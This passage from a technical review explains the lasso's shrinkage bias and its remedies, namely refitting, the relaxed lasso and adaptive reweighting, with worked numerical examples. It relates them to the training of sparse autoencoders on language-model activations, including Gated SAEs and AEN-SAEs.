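Analysts often choose λ by cross-validation, which fits the model on part of the data and picks the λ that best predicts the rest. This tends to miss the λ that would select exactly the right variables, even when one exists. *Least angle and ℓ1 penalized regression* (2008), a review of the lasso and related methods, explains that keeping out irrelevant variables may take a large λ, which shrinks the relevant coefficients so much that the model predicts badly. The best λ for prediction is smaller, and it lets in irrelevant variables with small coefficients that do little harm to the predictions.

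Meinshausen and Bühlmann proved this for a simple case in which the irrepresentable condition holds. The response depends on one predictor with coefficient s, and all the other predictors are pure noise. Suppose that λ has fallen to the point where the true predictor has a coefficient τ, still smaller than s, and the first noise predictor is about to enter. If λ falls a little further, both coefficients grow by the same small amount δ, and the expected squared prediction error changes by

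−2(s − τ)δ + 2δ²

The first term is the reduction in error from correcting the shrinkage. It is proportional to δ, whereas the added error is proportional to δ², so a small enough step always improves prediction. For example, if s is 0.5 and τ is 0.4, the error is lowest at δ = 0.05. The best predictor therefore includes the noise variable.

With the λ that is best for prediction, the lasso selects the right set only if the true coefficient reaches its full size before any noise variable enters. The probability of that approaches zero as the number of predictors grows, so the lasso selects the wrong set with probability approaching one.

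This result assumes that the analyst knows the best λ for prediction. Lyu, Tai and colleagues (2023), in *Inconsistency of cross-validation for structure learning in Gaussian graphical models*, proved that the λ chosen by cross-validation approaches this value as the sample grows. They also extended the result to correlated predictors, provided that few of them are relevant. In their simulations, cross-validation was among the first methods to find all the true variables, but its false discovery rate stayed well above zero however many observations they added. The extended Bayesian information criterion, which explicitly penalizes each additional variable, did much better.

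In simulations from *On cross-validated Lasso in high dimensions* (2016), the cross-validated lasso usually selected between 5 and 30 variables when only 4 had nonzero coefficients. In most settings, though, it estimated the coefficients more accurately than a lasso whose λ came from a theoretical formula. *Cross validation in LASSO and its acceleration* (2016) compares the λ with the lowest cross-validation error to one chosen for the best balance of true and false selections. In one simulated setting, the lasso selected 24% of the irrelevant variables and 93% of the true ones with the first λ, compared with 7.8% and 87% with the second.

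A common compromise is the one-standard-error rule, which picks the largest λ whose cross-validation error is within one standard error of the minimum. It selects fewer false variables but shrinks the coefficients more, because a single λ controls both selection and shrinkage.

### What this suggests for overcomplete dictionaries

If an SAE behaves like the lasso, shrinkage should make some latents fire on inputs that do not contain their concepts. This is most likely for latents whose atoms overlap with several atoms that are active together, like the fifth atom in the example. Latent activations cannot be negative, so the signs of the coefficients cannot produce the cancellation that let the lasso select the correct variables in Zhao and Yu's second case. Only atoms that point in partly opposite directions can cancel each other's effect. These claims about SAEs are inferred from regression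 results.

The irrepresentable condition depends on which atoms are active, so an overcomplete dictionary can satisfy it for some inputs. For example, it always holds when only one atom is active, as long as no other atom points in the same or the opposite direction. Chaudhry and colleagues state that overcomplete dictionaries for language models necessarily violate the condition, which is too strong as a claim about every input. Overcompleteness does rule out a guarantee based on small correlations alone. With 1,024 atoms in 256 dimensions, the largest absolute inner product between two atoms must be at least 0.054, which is above the limit of 0.032 for 16 active atoms.

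The number of false atoms should rise sharply with the number of active atoms. For randomly oriented atoms in a dictionary of this size, the rough calculation above (counting only positive inner products) gives about 0.05 false atoms per input when 16 are active and about 40 when 64 are active. Correlated atoms leave less room for error even when only 16 are active. If every pair has an inner product of 0.9, the total in the irrepresentable condition is 0.993 for every inactive atom, so small differences between the inner products could push the total over 1 for some atoms.

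Chaudhry and colleagues trained SAEs on synthetic data with 16 active atoms. All the designs worked reasonably well when the atoms were uncorrelated, but standard ones became unstable when the atoms' expected inner product was 0.9. This fits the prediction only loosely, because they reported explained variance and the share of latents that never fire, not how often latents fire on the wrong inputs.

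## Refitting the coefficients after selection

The most direct remedy for shrinkage bias is to use the lasso only to choose the predictors, then estimate their coefficients by ordinary least squares (OLS), which has no penalty. SAE researchers have tried this idea both on trained SAEs and as part of training.

### Least squares on the selected predictors

On the active atoms, the lasso's coefficients are G⁻¹D_Aᵀx − λG⁻¹s, and refitting removes the second term. In the example with four orthonormal atoms and λ = 1, refitting changes the code from 4, 2, 1 and 0 to 5, 3, 2 and 0. The squared error ‖x − Dh‖² falls from 3.64 to 0.64. The remaining error comes entirely from the fourth atom, which the lasso left out.

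Refitting also corrects the uneven shrinkage that correlated atoms cause. In the three-atom example where the penalty made the smallest coefficient the largest, refitting changes the lasso estimates (1.57, 1.57, 1.71) back to the true coefficients (3, 3, 1).

*Least Angle Regression* (Efron, Hastie and colleagues, 2004) describes an early version of refitting. Its algorithm, LARS, starts with all coefficients at zero and moves the coefficient of the predictor most correlated with the response. When a second predictor becomes equally correlated with the residual, LARS moves both coefficients together, and it adds later predictors in the same way. With a small modification, LARS computes the lasso solutions for every λ. The paper's "LARS–OLS hybrid" uses LARS to select the predictors and ordinary least squares to estimate their coefficients.

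Efron and colleagues point out that refitting always raises R², the share of the variance explained in the data used for fitting, but may not make the fit more accurate. Their main example uses ten measurements from each of 442 diabetes patients to predict how far the disease has progressed a year later. Once the model had four or more predictors, refitting raised R² by only about 0.01, from about 0.50.

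The gain from refitting was small because each LARS step moves the fit part of the way to least squares on the current predictors, and the squared error falls fastest at the start of a step. A step that goes halfway achieves three quarters of the possible reduction in error, so refitting adds only a third of what the step achieved. Late steps reduce the error only slightly, and refitting after them also adds little. Refitting matters more when the analyst stops early to get a short list of predictors, because the penalty is then still large.

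### What the theory guarantees

*Least squares after model selection in high-dimensional sparse models* (Belloni and Chernozhukov, 2013) analyzes this estimator under the name "OLS post-Lasso", or post-lasso for short. There are n observations, p predictors and noise with standard deviation σ. The relevant predictors are the s that an all-knowing analyst would choose to balance approximation error against variance. The table gives the typical size of the error in the fitted values, ignoring constant factors, when these s predictors approximate the truth well.

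| What the lasso selects | Error of the lasso | Error of post-lasso |
|---|---|---|
| General case | σ√(s log p / n) | σ√(s log p / n) |
| All relevant predictors and far fewer than s others | σ√(s log p / n) | of a smaller order |
| Exactly the relevant predictors | σ√(s log p / n) | σ√(s / n) |

The last entry is the error of an analyst who already knew the relevant predictors. The lasso has a larger error even when it selects exactly those predictors, because excluding irrelevant ones requires a large λ. If the predictors have length one, λ must exceed the largest inner product between the noise and any of the p predictors, which is roughly σ√(2 log p). With 1,024 predictors and σ = 1, that is about 3.7. If the predictors are also orthonormal, each large coefficient has a variance of 1 and a squared bias of about 14, and refitting removes only the bias.

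The result in the first row of the table is more surprising, because it holds even when the lasso misses relevant predictors. Post-lasso then sets their coefficients to zero. But the lasso tends to miss only predictors with small coefficients, and Belloni and Chernozhukov show that leaving these out adds an error of at most the order of the lasso's own error. Including m false predictors adds a further error of order σ√(m log p / n). Under conditions on the correlations, m is at most of the same order as s, so this error does not change the rate either.

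These results concern rates, so post-lasso can be less accurate than the lasso on a particular data set. Belloni and Chernozhukov also ran simulations with 100 observations of 500 predictors. Every pair of predictors had a correlation of 0.5, and five predictors had equal nonzero coefficients. When they were very small, all the methods performed similarly. At intermediate sizes, post-lasso was clearly more accurate than the lasso. With large coefficients, variants that dropped the smallest lasso coefficients before refitting did better than both.

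One of these variants removes coefficients from smallest to largest for as long as the refitted model's squared error stays within a limit. The recommended limit is halfway between the squared errors of the lasso and the full refit. In the earlier example where shrinkage caused the lasso to select a false fifth atom, the lasso's coefficients were about (3.85, 1.85, 0.85, 0, 0.38). Without the false atom, the refitted squared error is 0.64, below the limit of about 2.2, so the rule removes it. Removing the next smallest coefficient as well would raise the error to 4.64, so the rule stops there and returns 5, 3 and 2.

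### The relaxed lasso

Full refitting removes all the shrinkage, even when some of it is useful. Meinshausen (2007) proposed a method that removes an adjustable part, the relaxed lasso. It runs the lasso twice. The first run, with penalty λ, selects the active atoms. The second run uses only those atoms and a smaller penalty, and minimizes

½‖x − Dh‖² + φλ‖h‖₁

with φ between 0 and 1. Setting φ = 1 gives the ordinary lasso, and RDocumentation's *relaxo*, the manual page of an R package for the method, defines φ = 0 as least squares on the selected variables. For orthonormal atoms, the method sets values below λ to zero and reduces the others by φλ. With λ = 1 and φ = ½, the running example becomes 4.5, 2.5, 1.5 and 0. Meinshausen describes the solutions for orthonormal predictors as a continuum that includes both soft and hard thresholding.

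The second parameter, φ, eases the conflict between selection and prediction that arises when an analyst chooses λ by cross-validation. In the earlier example with one true predictor, the analyst can keep λ at the point where the first noise variable is about to enter and lower φ. This moves the true predictor's coefficient from 0.4 back toward 0.5 without admitting the noise variable.

Hastie and colleagues use a simpler version in their 2017 comparison, a weighted average of the lasso and least-squares coefficients on the lasso's active set:

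γ × lasso + (1 − γ) × least squares

This γ is a weight between 0 and 1, not the relative reconstruction bias of an SAE. The average equals G⁻¹D_Aᵀx − γλG⁻¹s, so γ multiplies the shrinkage term. With γ = ½, the average of (4, 2, 1, 0) and (5, 3, 2, 0) is (4.5, 2.5, 1.5, 0), which the original relaxed lasso also gives with φ = ½.

The two versions can differ when a coefficient would reach zero during the second run. Suppose a false fifth atom has inner products of 0.4 with the first three atoms and −0.2 with the fourth. The lasso gives it a coefficient of 0.08, but least squares on the same support gives −0.31. The original relaxed lasso with φ = ½ drops the false atom and returns (4.5, 2.5, 1.5, 0, 0). The even blend keeps it at −0.12, with the opposite sign from its lasso coefficient. The original version can therefore remove some false selections, whereas the blend almost always keeps every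 atom the lasso selected.

The blend's advantage is that it needs only one least-squares fit for each active set. Hastie and colleagues computed it for 100 values of λ and 10 values of γ, with 500 observations and 100 predictors, in less than 0.01 seconds. The widely used R package glmnet offers relaxed fits through a single option, as glmnet's *The Relaxed Lasso* explains. How well the blend predicts compared with other methods depends on the noise level.

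### Errors that refitting leaves in place

Refitting changes only the coefficients of atoms that the lasso selected, so an atom that the lasso missed stays at zero. In the running example, the fourth atom has a least-squares value of 0.8, but its coefficient stays at zero under both post-lasso and the relaxed lasso.

A false atom does less harm if the lasso has also found all the true ones. Without noise, least squares then gives the false atom a coefficient of exactly zero. The worst case combines both errors. Suppose the false fifth atom has an inner product of 0.4 with all four true atoms:

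| | Atom 1 | Atom 2 | Atom 3 | Atom 4 | False atom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True value | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Lasso, λ = 1 | 3.60 | 1.60 | 0.60 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Refitted | 4.75 | 2.75 | 1.75 | 0 | 0.62 |

The false atom now takes the place of the missing fourth atom. Refitting reduces its coefficient but cannot bring it to zero, and the coefficients of the first three atoms stay too low because those atoms overlap with the false one. Dropping small coefficients before refitting would not help, because the smallest lasso coefficient belongs to a true atom.

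Refitting also introduces a bias when the data are noisy, because the same data determine both the selection and the coefficients. Suppose that least-squares estimates are normally distributed around the true coefficient with variance 1, and that λ = 1. The lasso then selects a variable whose true coefficient is zero only if noise pushes its estimate above 1 or below −1. The average magnitude of the selected variable's coefficient is 1.53 after refitting, compared with 0.53 under the lasso. If a variable with a true coefficient of 1 is selected with the correct sign, its coefficient averages 1.80 after refitting and 0.80 under the lasso. Selection exaggerates the estimates, and refitting removes the shrinkage that partly offsets this.

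The mean squared errors for orthonormal atoms show when the trade is worthwhile. They include both the cases where the method selects the variable and those where it doesn't.

| True coefficient | Lasso | Half blend | Full refit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.72 | 0.79 | 1.11 |
| 3 | 1.94 | 1.26 | 1.07 |
| 5 | 2.00 | 1.25 | 1.00 |

Full refitting halves the error for a coefficient of 5 but makes it about five times as large for a coefficient of zero. If most candidates are irrelevant, the analyst needs a threshold λ above 1 for refitting.

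Degrees of freedom measure the same effect across a whole model. They are the sum of the covariances between each observation and its fitted value, divided by the noise variance, so they show how closely the fit follows the noise. Least squares on k predictors chosen in advance has k degrees of freedom. The lasso uses the data to choose its predictors, but its degrees of freedom still equal the expected number it selects, because shrinkage offsets the degrees of freedom added by the search. In a simulation by Hastie and colleagues with 70 observations and 30 predictors, the relaxed lasso generally had more degrees of freedom than selected predictors. Even with full refitting, it had fewer than best subset selection, which searches more aggressively.

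One way to avoid the bias is to select the variables on one half of the data and refit on the other. This makes the coefficient estimates independent of the noise that influenced the selection, but leaves each step with only half the observations.

### The debiased lasso

Despite its name, the debiased lasso is a method for computing confidence intervals and tests for individual coefficients. Ordinary confidence intervals from a refitted model may cover the true value less often than they should, because they are calculated as if the analyst had chosen the variables in advance.

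The debiased lasso does not refit a selected set. It adds a correction to every coefficient, including those at zero:

h + MDᵀ(x − Dh)

Here h is the lasso solution, and M is an approximate inverse of DᵀD, the Gram matrix of all the atoms, which has no exact inverse when there are more atoms than dimensions. Under suitable conditions, including a sufficiently sparse true code, the error of each corrected coefficient is approximately normal around zero, so an analyst can calculate a confidence interval for the coefficient.

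With the four orthonormal atoms, M is the identity matrix. The lasso code is (4, 2, 1, 0), and the inner products with the residual are (1, 1, 1, 0.8), so the corrected code is (5, 3, 2, 0.8). The correction removes the shrinkage but also makes the fourth coefficient nonzero, which gives the least-squares fit. In an overcomplete dictionary, nearly every coefficient would become nonzero. The method is therefore useful for testing whether one predictor matters, but not for interpretability research that needs a short list of active latents.

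### Rescaling the latents of a trained SAE

Wright and Sharkey applied a form of refitting to SAEs in 2024 and cited Belloni and Chernozhukov's post-lasso as a parallel. They trained an SAE with an L1 penalty on each layer of Pythia-70m, a small language model with 512-dimensional activations. Each SAE had 2,048 latents, with an average of about 13 to 80 active per token. In every layer but the last, the reconstructions were on average 11% to 16% shorter than the inputs.

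They then gave each latent a scaling factor, placed between the encoder and the decoder, and continued training without the penalty. With the encoder frozen, each input still activated the same latents as before. When they also trained parts of the encoder, far more latents became active, because the penalty no longer limited the number.

Wright and Sharkey measured each method's squared error and its effect on the language model's perplexity, which is the exponential of the model's average prediction loss per token. Replacing the model's activations with reconstructions raises perplexity, and the last column shows how much of that increase each method removed. All figures are averages over the layers.

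| Trained without the penalty | Reduction in squared error | Reduction in the perplexity increase |
|---|---|---|
| Scales only | 6.0% | 15.6% |
| Scales and decoder offset | 6.1% | 16.2% |
| Scales and whole decoder | 8.8% | 24.1% |
| Control: original SAE, penalty kept | 0.2% | 0.5% |

The control run shows that the gains did not come from extra training alone, but they are modest. Retraining the whole decoder still left reconstructions in the first five layers 2% to 8% shorter than the inputs on average, although some of that difference would remain in any imperfect fit, even an unbiased one.

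Like larger encoder weights, a single scale per latent cannot undo a constant shift. Suppose that a latent's true strength is 2 on half of its active inputs and 6 on the other half, and that the penalty shrinks these to 1 and 5. The scale with the smallest squared error is

(2 × 1 + 6 × 5) / (1² + 5²) = 32/26 ≈ 1.23

It turns the activations into 1.23 and 6.15. The weak activation is still 38% too low, and the strong one is now slightly too high. Post-lasso avoids this problem because it estimates the coefficients separately for each response, which in an SAE means for each input.

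The learned scales agree only partly with the one-latent calculation, which predicts that the penalty subtracts the same amount from every latent, however strong or frequent it is. Wright and Sharkey examined one layer in detail, using the version that retrained the whole decoder. Weak latents received larger scaling factors than strong ones, as a constant shift implies. The amount that retraining added to a latent's average activation was almost uncorrelated with the log of its strength (−0.08), which also fits. But that amount had a correlation of 0.57 with the log of the latent's frequency, so frequent latents gained more. Regression dilution does not explain this either, since it should affect rare latents most. Perhaps frequent latents tend to be active in different combinations from rare ones, which would change the shrinkage through the G⁻¹s term, but the experiment did not test this.

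### Refitting the activations on each input

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues tested the closer equivalent of post-lasso in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024). In their test, which Bal later repeated, they froze the decoder and the choice of latents and re-estimated only the activations. They trace the procedure to earlier methods, including the relaxed lasso and k-SVD, a 2006 algorithm that learns a dictionary in two alternating stages.

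To measure shrinkage, the experiment compared the effect of refitting on ReLU SAEs, trained with an L1 penalty, and on TopK SAEs, trained without one. Refitting tended to raise the activations of the ReLU SAEs but not those of the TopK SAEs, and it changed the TopK activations less overall. It reduced reconstruction error in both.

The reduction in error alone would be weak evidence of shrinkage. Refitting picks the values that minimize squared error for the given latents, so it cannot increase that error, whatever was wrong with the original activations. The upward changes are stronger evidence, because random encoder errors should not favor increases. Refitting also improved the language model's next-token predictions, which the procedure does not guarantee.

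Bal's toy-model replication of July 2026 found the same pattern, with activations rising by 22.5% in the L1 SAE but not in the TopK SAE. The two studies differ on how much of the TopK SAE's advantage refitting can remove. Gao and colleagues found that refitting closed only part of the gap in reconstruction error between ReLU and TopK SAEs. In Bal's experiments, the average squared error before refitting was 0.0143 for the L1 SAEs and 0.0106 for the TopK SAEs, with about four active latents in each. Applying the reductions of 91.2% and 64.8% to these averages gives about 0.0013 and 0.0037, which would make the L1 SAE more accurate. This estimate is rough because the percentages come from one pair of SAEs and the averages from three training runs of each kind, and the L1 SAEs had slightly more active latents. Still, it suggests that in the toy model the L1 SAE reconstructed less accurately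 mostly because of its activation values, whereas in language models its choice of latents and its dictionary were also worse.

Refitting every input is acceptable for a diagnostic test, but it gives up the speed of a single encoder pass.

### Gated SAEs

The Gated SAE of Rajamanoharan and colleagues learns to select latents and estimate their magnitudes together, in a single encoder pass. For each latent, the encoder computes a gate value and a magnitude. The gate value determines whether the latent is active, and the magnitude sets the activation of an active latent. Both use the same direction in activation space but have their own scale and offset. With the four orthonormal atoms as directions, a gate offset of −1 and a magnitude offset of 0, the encoder outputs 5, 3, 2 and 0. The L1 penalty applies only to the positive gate values. Gradient descent cannot train an on-or-off gate directly,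 so an extra loss term measures how well the positive gate values alone would reconstruct the input. These gate values therefore behave like a lasso code, here 4, 2, 1 and 0, but the SAE uses them only for selection. Their reconstruction uses a frozen copy of the decoder so that the shrunken code does not influence the dictionary.

In tests on models with up to 7 billion parameters, Gated SAEs typically needed about half as many active latents as standard SAEs for similar reconstruction quality. Rajamanoharan and colleagues report relative reconstruction bias for two models, and in both it was close to 1 for Gated SAEs, which means practically no overall shrinkage. For the statistical background, they cite Tibshirani's original lasso paper and the 2015 textbook by Hastie, Tibshirani and Wainwright. They also note that k-SVD learns in two stages, and they credit conversations about k-SVD with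 inspiring part of the work. They cite neither post-lasso nor the relaxed lasso, although both separate selection from estimation in much the same way.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues also tested how much of the Gated SAE's improvement came from correcting the magnitudes. They took standard SAEs trained on a one-layer language model, froze them, and learned a new scale and offset for the magnitude of each latent. An offset of 1 can restore activations that shrank from 2 and 6 to 1 and 5, which Wright and Sharkey's scales could not do. The adjustment removed the overall shrinkage but accounted for only a small part of the Gated SAE's advantage in how well the language model predicted text from the reconstructions. Most of the advantage must therefore have come from better encoder and decoder directions.

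An SAE learns its dictionary while the penalty is shrinking the activations, so the penalty can distort both. Refitting the activations afterwards does not correct the distortion in the dictionary. Ordinary regression does not have this limit, because its predictors are part of the data and the penalty cannot change them.

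## Penalizing large coefficients less: the adaptive lasso

The adaptive lasso keeps the penalty but weakens it for coefficients that look large, whereas refitting drops the penalty once the lasso has selected its predictors. *The Adaptive Lasso and Its Oracle Properties* (Zou, 2006) proposed the method to correct the lasso's bias while keeping the criterion convex.

### From an initial estimate to a weighted penalty

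The method has three steps:

1. Compute an initial estimate ĥⱼ of every coefficient, for example by least squares.
2. Give each coefficient the weight wⱼ = 1/|ĥⱼ|^γ, where the exponent γ is a positive number. (It has nothing to do with the relative reconstruction bias γ.)
3. Minimize ½‖x − Dh‖² + λ Σ wⱼ|hⱼ|.

The weights are fixed in the third step, so the criterion is convex and an ordinary lasso solver can minimize it. One divides each atom by its weight, runs the lasso, and divides the resulting coefficients by the same weights. (Zou's criterion has no factor ½, so his λ is twice the one here.)

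For orthonormal atoms with least squares as the initial estimate, the solution is sign(z) · max(|z| − λ/|z|^γ, 0). With λ = 1, the running example becomes:

| Least-squares value | Lasso | γ = 0.5 | γ = 1 | γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 4.55 | 4.80 | 4.96 |
| 3 | 2 | 2.42 | 2.67 | 2.89 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.29 | 1.50 | 1.75 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The largest coefficient now shrinks the least. Excluding more variables also shrinks large coefficients less than it does with the lasso. To raise the threshold from 1 to 2, the lasso needs λ = 2, which shrinks the coefficient of 5 by 2. The adaptive lasso with γ = 1 needs λ = 4 but shrinks that coefficient by only 0.8.

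### The oracle property

Fan and Li introduced the oracle property as a standard for methods that select and estimate at the same time. A method has it if, as the number of observations n grows,

- the probability that it selects exactly the relevant predictors approaches one, and
- its estimates of their coefficients have the same limiting normal distribution, with errors of order 1/√n, as least squares on the relevant predictors alone.

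The "oracle" in "oracle property" is an imaginary analyst who knows in advance which predictors matter. Zou proved that the adaptive lasso has the oracle property when the number of predictors is fixed, the predictors stay linearly independent in the limit, and the initial estimate has errors of order 1/√n, as least squares does. As the sample size n grows, the penalty λ must also satisfy two conditions: λ/√n must approach zero, and λn^((γ−1)/2) must approach infinity. For γ = 1, this means λ must grow without limit, but more slowly than √n.

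To see why both conditions are needed, suppose there are 10,000 observations, the noise has variance 1, and the predictors are uncorrelated and scaled to length √n = 100. The inner product of a predictor with the noise is then typically about 100, and the penalty keeps an irrelevant predictor out if λwⱼ is larger than that inner product. With γ = 1 and λ = 10, an irrelevant predictor has an initial estimate of about 0.01, so its weight is about 100 and λwⱼ is about 1,000, ten times the typical inner product. A predictor with a true coefficient of 2 has a weight of about 0.5, so λwⱼ is about 5. The penalty therefore shrinks its coefficient by about 5/10,000 = 0.0005, a twentieth of its standard error.

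The plain lasso must use the same λ for both predictors. Setting it to 1,000 to keep the irrelevant one out shifts the relevant coefficient by 0.1, or ten standard errors. Zou proved that this conflict persists in large samples. If λ grows no faster than √n, the probability of selecting the right predictors stays below one by a fixed margin. If λ grows faster, the estimation errors shrink more slowly than 1/√n, and the lasso can still select the wrong predictors when the irrepresentable condition fails.

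Zou simulated such a failure with three relevant predictors and an irrelevant one. The relevant predictors had correlations of −0.39 with each other and 0.23 with the irrelevant predictor, so the total in the irrepresentable condition was 3.14, above the limit of 1. The table gives the share of 100 data sets in which at least one value of λ selected exactly the right predictors.

| Observations, noise standard deviation | Lasso | Adaptive lasso, γ = 1 |
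|---|---|---|
| 60, 9 | 55% | 67% |
| 120, 5 | 51% | 89% |
| 300, 3 | 53% | 100% |

The lasso's success rate stays near one half because shrinkage pushes the irrelevant predictor into the model, and a λ that keeps it out exists only if the noise happens to push the other way.

The oracle property holds in the limit as the sample size grows while the true coefficients stay fixed. Zou warns that it does not guarantee the best predictions, and that the lasso can predict better than the adaptive lasso on difficult problems.

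### The nonnegative garrote and reweighted L1

Breiman's nonnegative garrote, published in 1995, is older than the lasso. It multiplies each least-squares coefficient by a factor cⱼ ≥ 0 and chooses the factors to minimize the squared error plus a penalty on their sum. In the running example, the factors are 0.96, 0.89, 0.75 and 0, which again give coefficients of 4.8, 2.67, 1.5 and 0. Zou showed that the garrote is the adaptive lasso with γ = 1 and the added constraint that no coefficient may have the opposite sign to its least-squares estimate.

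Candès, Wakin and Boyd (2007), in *Enhancing Sparsity by Reweighted L1 Minimization*, developed similar weights in signal processing. They wanted a penalty closer to the L0 count, which penalizes all nonzero coefficients equally. Their algorithm starts with all weights at 1 and finds the code with the smallest weighted L1 norm that fits the signal exactly. It then sets each weight to 1/(|hⱼ| + ε), for a small positive ε, and repeats.

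In one of their tests, the algorithm had to recover a signal of length 512, with 130 nonzero entries, from 256 random measurements. The first, unweighted solution missed 15 of the nonzero entries and included 141 false ones. One reweighting reduced these counts to 6 and 132, and a second made the recovery perfect. The large entries were mostly right from the start, and lowering their weights made it easier to find the small ones.

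Repeated reweighting amounts to minimizing a different penalty, the sum of log(|hⱼ| + ε). *Nonconvex Latent Optimally Partitioned Block-Sparse Recovery via Log-Sum and Minimax Concave Penalties* (2026) points out that this penalty keeps rising as coefficients grow, so it reduces the bias without eliminating it. When the data are noisy and the fit is not exact, repetition can make the bias worse. If we apply the same weights in the penalized criterion, with λ = 1 and ε close to zero, the coefficients in the running example settle at 4.79, 2.62, 1 and 0. The third returns to its lasso value because each round computes the weights from coefficients that the previous round has already shrunk.

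### Dependence on the initial estimate

The adaptive lasso is only as good as its initial estimate. In the previous section's hardest example, a false fifth atom had an inner product of 0.4 with all four true atoms, whose values were 5, 3, 2 and 0.8. Least squares on all five atoms gives the false atom a coefficient of zero and hence an infinite weight, so the adaptive lasso with γ = 1 returns 4.8, 2.67, 1.5, 0 and 0. The result is very different if the lasso supplies the initial estimate:

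| | Atom 1 | Atom 2 | Atom 3 | Atom 4 | False atom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lasso, λ = 1 | 3.60 | 1.60 | 0.60 | 0 | 1.00 |
| After one reweighting | 4.45 | 2.11 | 0.07 | 0 | 0.67 |
| After two | 4.78 | 2.53 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The lasso gave the false atom a larger coefficient than the third true atom, so it gets a smaller penalty weight. The second round removes the false atom, but by then it has also removed the third true atom.

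The fourth atom could not return, because a coefficient of zero gets an infinite weight. Fan and Lv (2010), in *A Selective Overview of Variable Selection in High Dimensional Feature Space*, call zero an "absorbing state" of the repeated procedure. They add that repeated reweighting with the SCAD or MCP penalty avoids this because the weight at zero is finite.

Candès and colleagues include ε for the same reason, and recommend setting it slightly below the expected size of the nonzero entries. However, a coefficient wrongly set to zero can still stay there when its weight is finite. In one of their small examples, the true code is (0, 1, 0), but the unweighted solution is (⅓, 0, ⅓). They show that weights of 3, 1 and 3 would recover the true code. Their algorithm would not find such weights starting from the unweighted solution, because it gives the middle entry the largest weight for any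 value of ε.

With more predictors than observations, least squares has no unique solution to use as the initial estimate. An SAE faces this problem on every input because its dictionary is overcomplete. Zou suggests using ridge regression instead, but leaves open whether the oracle property would still hold. Fan and Lv mention starting with all coefficients at zero, which makes the lasso the first estimate when the penalty is SCAD or MCP. Zhang objects that the adaptive lasso needs an initial estimate good enough to give most relevant predictors small penalties and most irrelevant ones large penalties.

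### Adaptive weights in a sparse autoencoder

Following Zou's steps exactly would also mean solving two regressions for every token. Chaudhry and colleagues avoid this by replacing the initial estimate with a running average of each latent's activation. Their adaptive elastic net SAE (AEN-SAE) minimizes the average over inputs of

½‖x − x̂‖² + λ₁ Σ wᵢhᵢ + λ₂‖h‖²

An elastic net is a regression that combines an L1 penalty with a squared L2 penalty. The squared term is meant to keep the code from changing abruptly when active atoms overlap.

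After each training batch, the running average of latent i moves slightly toward its mean activation in that batch, counting zeros. In the settings for the largest experiment, the new batch contributes 0.01%. The method then averages the running averages of the 5% most active latents to get a reference value, and sets

wᵢ = (reference / running average of latent i)^γ

with γ = 0.5 and a tiny constant added to the denominator. A latent whose average is a quarter of the reference gets a weight of 2. Clipping keeps all weights between 0.01 and 10, so a latent at 1% of the reference or less gets a weight of about 10.

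Much like a coefficient at zero in the adaptive lasso, a latent that starts badly might never become useful, because its average would fall and its weight would rise to the maximum. Chaudhry and colleagues therefore kept all weights at 1 for the first 4,000 training steps and, in their experiments on Pythia 70M, phased in the adaptive weights over the next 2,000.

Zou's method gives each coefficient in a regression its own weight, whereas AEN-SAE gives each latent one weight for the whole data set, which depends on how often the latent fires as well as how strongly. Suppose two latents both have an activation of 5 when they fire, but one fires on 10% of tokens and the other on 0.1%. Their averages are 0.5 and 0.005, so with γ = 0.5 the rare latent gets ten times the weight, unless clipping changes this ratio. Zou's method would give the two activations the same weight. Within a single latent,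 the AEN-SAE penalty has the same slope for an activation of 2 as for one of 6. If the four latents in the running example had equal running averages, adaptive weighting would give their penalties the same slope, as the lasso does.

### Results against TopK

Chaudhry and colleagues compared AEN-SAEs with TopK SAEs on two language models, using 4,096 latents for Pythia 70M and 131,072 for Llama 3.1 8B. Explained variance is the share of the variance in the model's activations that the reconstructions capture. Dead latents are those that did not fire during a long window of training.

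| Model and approximate number of active latents | Explained variance, TopK | Explained variance, AEN | Dead latents, TopK | Dead latents, AEN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 16 | 0.680 | 0.632 | 2.3% | 6.6% |
| Pythia, 32 | 0.760 | 0.719 | 13.9% | 1.3% |
| Pythia, 128 | 0.904 | 0.854 | 12.0% | 3.1% |
| Llama, 32 | 0.505 | 0.199 | 88.0% | 55.4% |
| Llama, 64 | 0.580 | 0.400 | 80.2% | 45.0% |
| Llama, 128 | 0.656 | 0.469 | 80.3% | 39.3% |

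On Pythia and Llama, AEN-SAEs always explained less variance than TopK SAEs, but they had fewer dead latents in every comparison except the sparsest one on Pythia. The gap in explained variance was modest on Pythia and large on Llama, where an AEN-SAE with about 126 active latents explained less than a TopK SAE with 32. AEN-SAEs did better on both measures only on synthetic data with strongly overlapping atoms. With about 16 active latents, they explained 50.7% of the variance and 40.9% of their latents were dead, while TopK SAEs explained 47.0% and 97.7% of their latents were dead.

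The comparison of dead latents puts TopK SAEs at a disadvantage, because researchers usually train them with an auxiliary loss that revives dead latents. Chaudhry and colleagues left such aids out of every model, to equalize the amount of computation and to test whether the designs could prevent dead latents without help. The results therefore do not show that AEN-SAEs would have fewer dead latents than TopK SAEs trained in the usual way.

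It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from the adaptive weights. AEN-SAEs spread activity more evenly across latents than TopK SAEs do. On Pythia, with about 128 active latents, the most active tenth of latents accounted for 48% of activity in the AEN-SAE, compared with 86% for TopK. Chaudhry and colleagues attribute this to heavier penalties on frequently active latents, but their formula gives those latents the lightest penalties.

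Adaptive weights did not work well without the squared term. When the synthetic atoms were uncorrelated, SAEs trained this way settled near the true number of active atoms, as Zou's theory would suggest. But when the atoms overlapped strongly, most settings collapsed to fewer than two active latents per input, and many also collapsed on Pythia. With the squared term but no adaptive weights, SAEs on Pythia had too many active latents, more than 200.

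### Whether the shrinkage is gone

Chaudhry and colleagues' measurements do not support their abstract's claim that adaptive reweighting "eliminates shrinkage bias". On Pythia with about 128 active latents, the L1 magnitude of the reconstructions was 0.876 times that of the inputs for AEN-SAEs and 0.954 times for TopK.

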